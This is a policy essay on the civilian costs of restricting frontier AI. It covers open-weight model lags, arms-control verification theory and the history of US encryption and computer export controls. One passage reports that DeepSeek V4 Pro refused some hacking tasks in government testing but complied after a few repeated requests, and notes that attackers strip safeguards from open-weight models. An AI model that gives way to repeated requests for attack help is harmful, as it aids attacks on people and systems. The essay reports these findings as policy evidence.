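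Even optimists describe the gains from AI so far as modest, but gains from new technologies often come late. Rinehart (2026) reminded a US Senate committee that factories built before electric power had one large engine driving all the machines through belts. Electricity made a better layout possible, but owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Furman thinks AI is at a similar stage. He guesses that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from it, most have hardly started, and some are less productive for now because their staff are still experimenting. A country denied AI for a month in 2026 would therefore lose less than it would if the same restriction came after its firms had reorganised around AI.

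Investment in data centres is much larger and easier to measure, but it is the cost of supplying AI. Users benefit only from what the data centres do for them, so adding the investment to their benefit would count a cost as a gain. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. In Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, the American spending raises the country's output by only 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment.

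If a government stopped a company from serving foreign customers, the company would still have its data centres and could use the same chips to serve customers at home, possibly at a lower price. Any drop in profit would be a loss to its owners, separate from the loss to users.

The benefits to science are the hardest to estimate. Carollo and colleagues list three examples of AI speeding up research: the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the coding tools that AI researchers now use. A proof or a new drug can benefit people everywhere, including those who had no access to the model, so denying AI to one country's scientists could deprive other countries of benefits too.

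Still, the harm a restriction does to science usually depends on how long it delays a discovery. If a laboratory has to wait four months for a substitute that can do the same work, the result arrives four months late. That delay could lead to deaths if the result is a vaccine, but would do very little harm for most theorems. Some scientific AI, such as AlphaFold, is also separate from the general-purpose models that governments are considering restricting. A biologist who lost access to every frontier chatbot could still use AlphaFold to predict protein shapes.

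### Why total value is the wrong measure

As with Brazil's reactors, the better measure is the forgone benefit. A simple way to estimate it is:

**forgone benefit = users × (value of the denied model − value of the substitute) × time + cost of disruption + cost of lost confidence in future supply**

Value here means what a product is worth to its user minus its price, so a slightly worse but much cheaper substitute may be nearly as good a deal.

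Suppose a government cuts 50 million people off from a model for 18 days, or 0.6 of a month. If the model is worth $30 a month more to each of them than the best substitute, each user loses $18 and the total loss is about $0.9 billion. If they have no substitute and the model is worth $100 a month to them, each loses $60 and the total is about $3 billion. Both cases affect the same number of people for the same time, so counting only users would miss a threefold difference in cost.

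Disruption adds to both figures. A company that has built software on one model has to adapt and retest it for another, and a sudden cutoff, like the one that hit Anthropic's customers in June 2026, leaves no time to prepare. Much of the disruption comes in the first days, so an 18-day cutoff could disrupt a business almost as badly as a much longer one, although users' other losses would be far smaller.

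Lost confidence can cost more than the cutoff because it also affects people who never lost access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 million other users worry they might be next and switch to a model they control, which is worth $5 a month less to each of them. Together they would lose $1 billion a month for as long as they stayed away. India's experience with fuel for its Tarapur reactors similarly made other buyers nervous about American supply.

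Open-weight models offer some protection against this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a user has such a model, its developer can't change or withdraw it. For a government or a bank, that assurance may be worth a few months' lag in quality.

The formula simplifies by assuming that each month without access causes the same loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. But people also get better at using a substitute with practice, which could reduce the loss in later months. Estimates based on a survey about one month therefore become less reliable as the restriction gets longer.

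### How far behind are the substitutes?

Researchers usually express the gap between two models as a lag, which they find by looking up when a leading model first reached the substitute's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and had a lag of 177 days.

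Other measurements give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average of four months for the best open-weight models between January and May 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable in June as an OpenAI model from the previous December (CAISI 2026).

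| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Substitute | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | General | 8 months |
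| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The results differ partly because they come from different tests and partly because of timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. All of these comparisons are with publicly available models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

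Chinese models could also fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If that happened, users would lose more from every later restriction on American models, because the main substitute would be worse.

The length of the lag doesn't measure the loss in dollars. Epoch AI's four-month gap was 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A programmer who leaves a model to work alone for hours would probably notice that difference, while someone who wants a recipe or a polite email might not.

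The consumer survey allows a rough guess at what such a lead is worth. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value of a month's access rose from $98 to $124.50, while models also improved a lot. If better models explain the whole $26.50 increase, going back eight months would cost the average American user that much each month, which is close to the invented $30 above. Some of the increase probably came from people finding new uses for chatbots, so the loss for an ordinary consumer may be smaller. The loss for businesses, which the survey doesn't measure, could easily be larger.

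People's choices when they have access to every model are also informative. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who use AI used open models, even though these are often cheap or free. The leading products may be considerably better for most people, or just better known and easier to use. Open models have been gaining share quickly on services that let programmers switch between many models, where customers tend to be expert, heavy users.

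AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 to run with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on the test, but plenty of ordinary work does not need the best model. People who know about the cheaper model and still pay for a more expensive one presumably get something extra from it, which they would lose if a government took the expensive model away.

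### The newest model, every frontier model, or the chips

A government could block access to a single new model, every frontier model, or the chips needed to run them. Users would lose much more under some of these restrictions than others, because each leaves them with a different substitute.

If a government withholds only the newest model, users keep the previous version and whatever rival companies offer. The loss is small for most of them, and it is temporary. Open-weight models are about three months behind, so after about three months anyone can download something as good, and little loss remains. If the 50 million users in the invented example each lost $30 a month for three months, the total would be $4.5 billion. If the substitute improved steadily until it caught up, the total would be half that.

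A rule that withheld every frontier model, including new ones as they appeared, would keep users three to eight months behind, depending on whose estimate is right. If 50 million users each lost $30 a month, the total loss would be $18 billion a year for as long as the rule lasted. Some users would lose more than others. A German company could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, but if its customers or regulators objected to Chinese models, it would have to use something like Amazon Ergo, which is about twice as far behind.

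Denying a country chips can take away more civilian benefit than denying it American models, because open-weight models need chips too. A country might be able to download Kimi K3 but have nowhere to run it. Its people would have to rely on models small enough for an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier's performance within a year. These people would be further behind the frontier than people who had lost only American models, and a home graphics card can't serve a hospital or a bank with thousands of staff.

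A ban on chip exports alone might have almost no effect on ordinary users at first. They could keep using models in foreign data centres over the internet, and the chips already in their country would keep working for years. The loss would grow as the country failed to add capacity and its own developers couldn't train new models. It would become severe if the supplier also cut off remote access, because users could no longer rely on foreign data centres to make up for the missing chips.

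Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. People would keep the models they already had but lose improvements that would otherwise have come. They would find few better models elsewhere, because the leading developers would all be under the same cap. The forgone benefit would start near zero and grow every year. Finke notes that most proposals of this kind plan for an end to the restrictions, because broad limits hold back the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

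### Cheap denial is often weak denial

Hackers can use the same substitutes as everyone else, so the lag before open-weight models catch up limits both what civilians lose when a particular model is restricted and how much security the restriction adds. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. Policy researchers call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. AISI found that the buffer for hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

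A criminal refused the best American model can still do real damage with a substitute. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which the developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Substitutes are somewhat better at ordinary work than at dangerous work, which makes the trade-off less severe. Epoch AI's estimate of their lag is two or three months longer for hacking than for general ability, although it measured the two at different times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained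 full control, whereas the best American models did so about half the time. Yet Epoch AI's and Raschka's figures suggest that on ordinary tasks an open-weight model is only three or four months behind. Restricting the strongest models could therefore hinder attackers a lot for a while, with fairly little loss to office workers.

That advantage may not last. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The test network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to weakly protected companies than to well-defended ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few months later, may well do better.

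An attacker can also switch models more easily than a legitimate business can. A bank that changes models has to check its contracts, protect its customers' data and test its software again. A criminal can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers asked a few more times. The same substitute could therefore suit the criminal much better than the bank, in which case restricting frontier AI would make civilians lose a lot without improving security much.

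## Why does wide civilian use make agreements to restrict a technology harder?

People who lose access to a useful technology have a reason to press their government to restore it, and they are harder to ignore when there are many of them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give a different reason why governments struggle to control technologies with many civilian uses. A government that signs an arms control agreement wants to check that the other side is complying, which may mean sending inspectors into foreign factories and bases. If those sites also use the technology for other purposes, the inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. A country may therefore refuse to sign even if its civilians would lose nothing under the agreement.

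### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe describe every dual-use technology by two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on whether the two look different, whether firms develop them differently, whether armies deploy them differently from civilians, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship's heavy guns and armour clearly distinguish it from a cargo ship. Biological equipment is much harder to judge. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

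The second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the idea from the economics of general-purpose technologies and judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ a lot. For example, armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches.

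When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is hard to detect, so governments need inspections. But inspections are dangerous for the country that admits them if the technology is used throughout its military and civilian economy. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it isn't secretly making armed drones might also learn the weak points of the country's military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how the company designs its power systems. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about the military secrets and somewhat less about the commercial ones.

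Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Governments need few inspections and would lose little from them. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects. Governments rely on their own intelligence or limit what inspectors see. Examples: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. Governments need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". Governments need inspections and can't tolerate them. Examples: anti-satellite weapons, recent drones |

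Wide civilian use alone does not prevent an agreement. Ships have many military and commercial uses, yet the great naval powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The agreement included no inspections, but their intelligence services could tell from the guns, the armour and the way a shipyard worked whether it was building a warship.

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe counted 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to deliver them, since the industrial revolution. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both properties as high or low, then looked at whether governments reached an agreement, how governments checked compliance and what their negotiators worried about. By the researchers' grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are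 neutral and none contradicts it.

### Nuclear technology: hard to distinguish, but narrow in use

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology low on both properties. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful nuclear programmes would be closest to having a bomb. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

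*Dual Use Deception* argues that governments accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. They produce electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, and that list has barely grown in seventy years. An inspector who sees everything in a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal their nuclear companies' secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear programme. Inspections also benefited West Germany, which could show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspectors too, which eased the worry that only other countries' firms would be exposed to spying.

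Other scholars explain the treaty by the interests of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading and pushed other countries into joining. The two explanations are compatible, since superpower pressure can explain why countries joined, and the isolation of nuclear technology can explain why they could let inspectors in without risking much else.

Klyman and Piliero write of a "sharp distinction" between civil and military nuclear programmes, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise calls nuclear technology separable by enrichment level and AI completely inseparable. This seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe, but Klyman and Piliero are thinking of countries that run their reactors on imported fuel, while Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of enrichment and reprocessing plants. An inspector with a sample can easily tell reactor uranium from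 bomb uranium, but the plants that make them can look identical from outside.

Both descriptions are right, but the sharp line between civilian and military nuclear use exists partly because inspectors measure the material and many countries have agreed to import fuel, which leaves them with no plant whose purpose is in doubt. Suppliers can draw that line without depriving anyone of electricity. AI suppliers couldn't draw it in the same way by selling access to a model while keeping the model itself, because a model's answers can be harmful in themselves, whereas electricity can't be made into a bomb.

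### Why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed

Space technology went from the best of the four combinations to the worst. The first satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts could usually identify a Soviet one from its orbit and radio signals. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for checking compliance. American officials believed their own intelligence was good enough, and they saw little reason for either side to cheat, since ballistic missiles were a better way to deliver a warhead.

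During the 1970s the military and civilian uses of space became harder to tell apart. Crewed spacecraft and space stations could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors depended on them too.

The Carter administration opened talks on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help, but letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems could create "an unacceptable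 risk" to secret information. Talks in the late 1980s failed too, even though the same two governments agreed in 1987 to very intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe dispute the usual explanation, which is bad relations between the superpowers. They note that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the two countries had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June. This is a good argument against blaming the Cold War alone, but a weaker one against the suspicion that Washington didn't want a ban. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and Reagan hoped to put missile defences in space. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that technical evidence can't settle how much uncertainty a government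 should accept, so opponents of a treaty can always call the remaining uncertainty intolerable.

The case also can't show that wide use ruined the talks, because how widely the technology was used and how easily its uses could be told apart both changed in the same decade. The history of rockets suggests that difficulty telling uses apart can be enough to prevent an agreement. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, which had few uses at the time. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch pads, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. Once missiles moved into underground silos, reconnaissance satellites could distinguish them from space launchers. The United States then dropped its demand for inspections, and agreements followed.

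### Lost secrets or lost benefits?

A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have left weather and communications satellites in orbit, and only the Soviet request about the Shuttle directly threatened a civilian programme. Lost civilian benefits were therefore not the main obstacle in the talks. The simpler account, that controls fail because users press for relief from their losses, doesn't explain why these talks failed very well.

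In general, though, that account and Vaynman and Volpe's are hard to separate, because both predict that the same technologies will be difficult to control. If governments can't tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they can't restrict the military uses without also restricting civilians, who lose a lot if many of them use it. Controls on such technologies would therefore be difficult even if nobody had secrets to protect.

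Export controls offer the cleanest test of whether restrictions fail because of lost civilian benefits or fear of inspectors. A supplier that refuses to sell may want to check where its goods end up, but it doesn't have to open its own factories to a rival, so fear of inspectors can't explain much if it later agrees to sell. If controls on a popular product collapse after customers and sellers complain, the likely cause is lost benefits. Lost benefits can't explain the failure of an agreement that would leave every civilian user alone.

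Objectors who have lost access want licences and exemptions, while companies worried about spying want to keep inspectors out of some of their facilities. A way of checking compliance that revealed nothing else would satisfy the companies but would not help users who had lost access.

Vaynman and Volpe count export-control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as a kind of arms control. They note that members give up sales by joining, which is a simpler kind of cost. But they consider these groups harder to test their theory on, because the groups cover many different goods and have many members with their own disputes.

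### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that arms control is possible even when a technology has wide civilian use. The convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into civilian plants. All but four countries have joined, even though the chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances and supplies nearly every other industry. Many of its plants could switch to making poison gas fairly quickly, and it may be impossible to tell from outside what a plant is producing.

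Western governments had insisted on compulsory inspections from the start of the talks in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to address chemical companies' fear of losing trade secrets. They settled on "managed access", which lets inspectors visit any site but allows the owners to lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. The industry helped write these procedures. It was used to government inspectors at home, and by the 1990s its technology was mature enough that a competitor would not gain much from seeing it.

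The companies' complaints were about secrecy, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's account well. But the convention also took very little away from civilians. Its strictest rules apply to nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use, while factories can still buy chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The simpler account would therefore also predict the convention's success.

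The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspections, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted. The United States saw little military value in the weapons, had already decided to end its own programme, and expected the Soviets to have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, and other governments had difficulty detecting it.

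Governments later tried to add inspections, but the effort collapsed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies had strongly opposed it because they wanted to protect their research. According to Daley, negotiators also disagreed over export controls and over research into defences against biological attack. The dispute over export controls was about lost benefits, since some developing countries wanted suppliers to stop withholding equipment from them.

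These two treaties expose a weakness in the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals and modern biotechnology the same scores because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies that governments can control through inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone. They based this on whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each negotiation, which someone predicting the outcome beforehand would not have known.

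The chemical industry plausibly had less to fear from inspections than biotechnology did, because it was old and had few secrets left, while biotechnology was young and full of valuable research. If so, the danger of inspections depends more on how much an inspector could steal than on how many uses a technology has. Frontier AI ranks high on both measures, because people use it for almost everything and its developers guard their training methods closely.

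### How strong is the evidence?

The claim that wide use makes agreements harder rests on far fewer than 29 episodes. Sixteen concern technologies like ships and aircraft, whose military versions are easy to recognise. All sixteen produced some kind of agreement, although in three the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone: modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe list no failed talks on motor vehicles, only an absence of agreements. They count that absence as strong support for the claim, but treat the absence of agreements on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want agreements.

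Biotechnology comes closest to a direct test of the theory, because it is the only technology in the data that gained many more uses while its military and civilian uses remained equally hard to tell apart. In 1925, when it had few uses, governments agreed only not to use biological weapons against one another. In 1972, when its civilian uses were already widespread in Vaynman and Volpe's judgment, governments banned the weapons outright. The theory suggests the opposite, although neither treaty included inspections, and the later failure to add them does fit the theory. The dates are also debatable. Vaynman and Volpe start the second period in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but by their own account commercial uses multiplied only after a breakthrough in genetic engineering in 1973. If so, governments signed the 1972 convention just before the growth of the industry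 that would later resist inspections.

All the scores depend on judgement. When a technology looks easy to distinguish in one respect and hard in another, researchers using the codebook must decide which matters more. Vaynman and Volpe published the codebook and their reasoning for every case, so readers can check the scores, but they were scoring evidence for their own theory. Because so few cases fall in the dead zone, reclassifying one or two would change the results considerably.

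### Does the theory apply to AI?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The purpose of an AI system is hidden in its software, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings to tell a military system from a civilian one. Governments would refuse, because the same algorithms will be used in many other weapons and products. They think this would block limits on military AI even if rival governments agreed the limits were in their interest. They are more hopeful about rules on how states behave, which don't require anyone to look inside the technology.

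*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly warns that AI inspectors may need access to source code, hardware or the models themselves, whereas nuclear inspectors can do their job without seeing much valuable research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no test comparable to nuclear measurements can show whether an AI system will do harm.

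The forecast goes beyond the data. Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles that deliver them, leaving out components, tools of production and technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity. Semiconductors and high-performance computers would both have counted as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no arms control agreement limits either, so including them would have seemed to support the theory. They were excluded partly because governments had never had much reason to limit them, which makes the absence of treaties weak evidence. The same exclusion rules out AI, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as an enabling technology. The closest cases in the data are cyber weapons and drones. Governments considered limits on both but agreed on none, which gives the forecast some support.

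The theory is also about agreements that rivals have to verify, so it applies much less to a supplier that stops selling, as the United States did with advanced chips for China. Allies that agree to deny a technology to another country could avoid most of the problem, because they control their own exports and don't need to inspect that country.

Even for agreements between rivals, AI may be easier to inspect at some stages than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the theory separately to four stages: a model's inputs, its capabilities, the products built on it and the way organisations deploy them. Military and civilian uses overlap at all four. For example, a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey finds computing power the most promising place to look for a difference between military and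 civilian use, but concedes that the computers that model the climate could also run military simulations.

Governments could avoid this problem by measuring how much computing power a developer uses, whatever its purpose. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Large data centres are easy to see and use a lot of electricity, so a big run is hard to hide completely. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a run was military or civilian. But they would still need information about the chips, the network and the work being done on them, which could reveal how quickly a country can expand its computing power or how a leading company trains its models.

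Cryptographic methods might eventually prove the size of a training run without revealing anything else, but Daley considers it unproven that they would work against a hostile state. Better tools for analysing the data could make agreement harder, because they would help inspectors catch cheating but also help them work out secrets from records that had seemed harmless.

A cap on the size of training runs, like the one Finke considers, would hold back civilian AI models as well as military ones, whereas a duty to declare large runs would take nothing from people who use AI. Governments that chose a cap to avoid having to distinguish civilian from military models would face complaints from civilians about what they had lost, and would also have to protect secrets from inspectors.

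## What happened when governments restricted encryption, computers and satellites?

Past export controls are better evidence than treaties of whether losses to civilians weaken a restriction, because fear of inspectors plays little part in export controls. The United States has restricted three technologies with large civilian markets: encryption software, powerful computers and commercial satellites. It eventually loosened all three sets of rules, but at very different speeds, and losses to civilians were only one reason it did so.

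### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called the key, can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces, so the United States put it on its munitions list of exports licensed as weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that each export sale needed a licence naming the final customer. Getting one took weeks or months, and officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications,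 agreed to faster approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month.

American companies therefore sold weakened versions of their software abroad. Netscape, the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, came with 128-bit encryption at home and 40-bit encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

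U.S. export rules often left Americans with weak encryption too, although no law limited encryption at home. According to Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, a typical American computer firm made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and if the version sold at home was stronger, foreign customers would have known they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore left strong encryption out altogether.

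The US government spared some of the customers who would have lost the most from its restrictions. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for transferring money, and foreign branches of American companies could usually get a licence for strong encryption, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered. Other foreign companies and private individuals bore most of the remaining burden.

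These people had many alternatives. A security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and anyone could download free programs. But the Council's committee found that very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, and people used separate security programs less because they were inconvenient. Several foreign products were also badly designed, including a British one that accepted a one-character key, though the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were safer.

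The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption around the world. Few Americans encrypted their messages either, so lack of interest was probably part of the reason for the slow spread, and the committee could not say how much the controls had contributed.

Powerful governments designed their own encryption, so the controls did little to expose their secrets. The NSA gained more from ordinary people leaving their messages unprotected. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, but when many do, even weak encryption makes the sorting much harder and fills the interceptor's disks. Much of the security benefit therefore came from leaving civilians unprotected, and officials could not let them protect their messages without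 giving up that benefit.

The harm from encryption controls grew quickly once people began to shop and bank on the web. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* warned that the controls could cost American encryption makers as much as $60 billion in sales by the end of the decade. That forecast covered one industry and did not include what foreign users lost.

At first the US government tried to exchange looser export rules for access to people's encryption keys. In 1993 it promoted an 80-bit system with a trap door for official use, which few people adopted. In 1996 it offered companies two years of fairly free exports of 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government freed 56-bit exports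 more generally that September, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products.

Software was also hard to stop at a border. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a grand jury investigated him for more than a year before the case was dropped. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that was easy for computers to scan, and the government did not challenge it. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish encryption code online and won in two courts on free-speech grounds. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first and the rehearing never happened. The rulings put pressure on the government, but the courts never settled whether the controls were constitutional.

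By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. European governments wanted strong encryption after learning that an American-led network was intercepting commercial communications. The American armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies wouldn't build good security into products they couldn't export. In September Vice-President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the government would relax its controls on encryption exports.

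The rules of 14 January 2000 freed most retail encryption products, regardless of key length. The government kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite the rollback of encryption controls as a reason for caution about restricting AI.

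The weakened encryption still caused problems after the rules changed, because programmers had left the code in place and many web servers still supported the old export settings. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that put websites including the NSA's at risk. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick a browser and a website into using a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old rules had allowed in exported software. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described above to be equally safe, and breaking a 512-bit one took several hours of rented computing and cost about $100.

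Two similar attacks followed, Logjam in 2015 and DROWN in 2016. The researchers who found DROWN estimated that it threatened a third of all servers offering encrypted web connections. Research on these attacks proved that criminals could exploit the old settings, though it did not show that many had. But people were still at risk fifteen years after the controls ended, and the formula for forgone benefit leaves out that risk.

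### The 1987 estimate of what controls cost

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members agreed on a common list of restricted goods, but American rules went further. A foreign company that used an American component in a product could need the US government's permission to sell that product, even to another ally.

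In January 1987 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Balancing the National Interest*, a study of these controls. In an appendix, *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, Finan estimated that the controls cost the United States $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

Finan had trade data on the effect of controls for only one product group, the analytic instruments that laboratories use to identify and measure substances. The United States had loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the CoCom rules on these instruments, and he estimated from the change in exports that the American rules had reduced sales by 7 to 12 per cent. He applied a rate of 10 per cent to all goods that needed an individual licence for sale to CoCom countries other than Canada. He used a somewhat higher rate, based partly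 on interviews, for sales to other Western countries. He used half the rate for goods that companies could ship under bulk licences and a tenth of it for goods that needed no licence application.

These steps gave an estimate of $5.9 billion in lost sales to Western countries. Finan added $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc, assuming that without the controls American firms would have won half their usual share of the market. The other $2 billion covered paperwork, refused licences, reduced research and lost profits, at about half a billion dollars each. To estimate job losses, he assumed that 25,800 jobs were lost for every billion dollars of lost exports.

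Finan called the 10 per cent figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. He thought the $9.3 billion total was too low, because it left out long-term effects and the sales that American parts makers lost when foreign manufacturers avoided their components. But the total counts some money twice, since companies' research spending and profits come out of their sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole total as lost sales, although only $7.3 billion of it was lost exports.

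More fundamentally, lost sales overstate the loss to a country. In *Export Controls*, a report for Congress, Elwell (2000) pointed out that the workers and factories that would have made the exports can make something else, though less profitably. From studies of other trade restrictions, he guessed that the real loss was 5 to 35 per cent of lost sales. On that basis, Finan's $7.3 billion would mean a loss of $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. For 1995, Elwell estimated a loss of $500 million to $14 billion, or at most 0.2 per cent of GDP. He added that controls might also slow long-run growth by discouraging innovation, but the evidence for this was much weaker.

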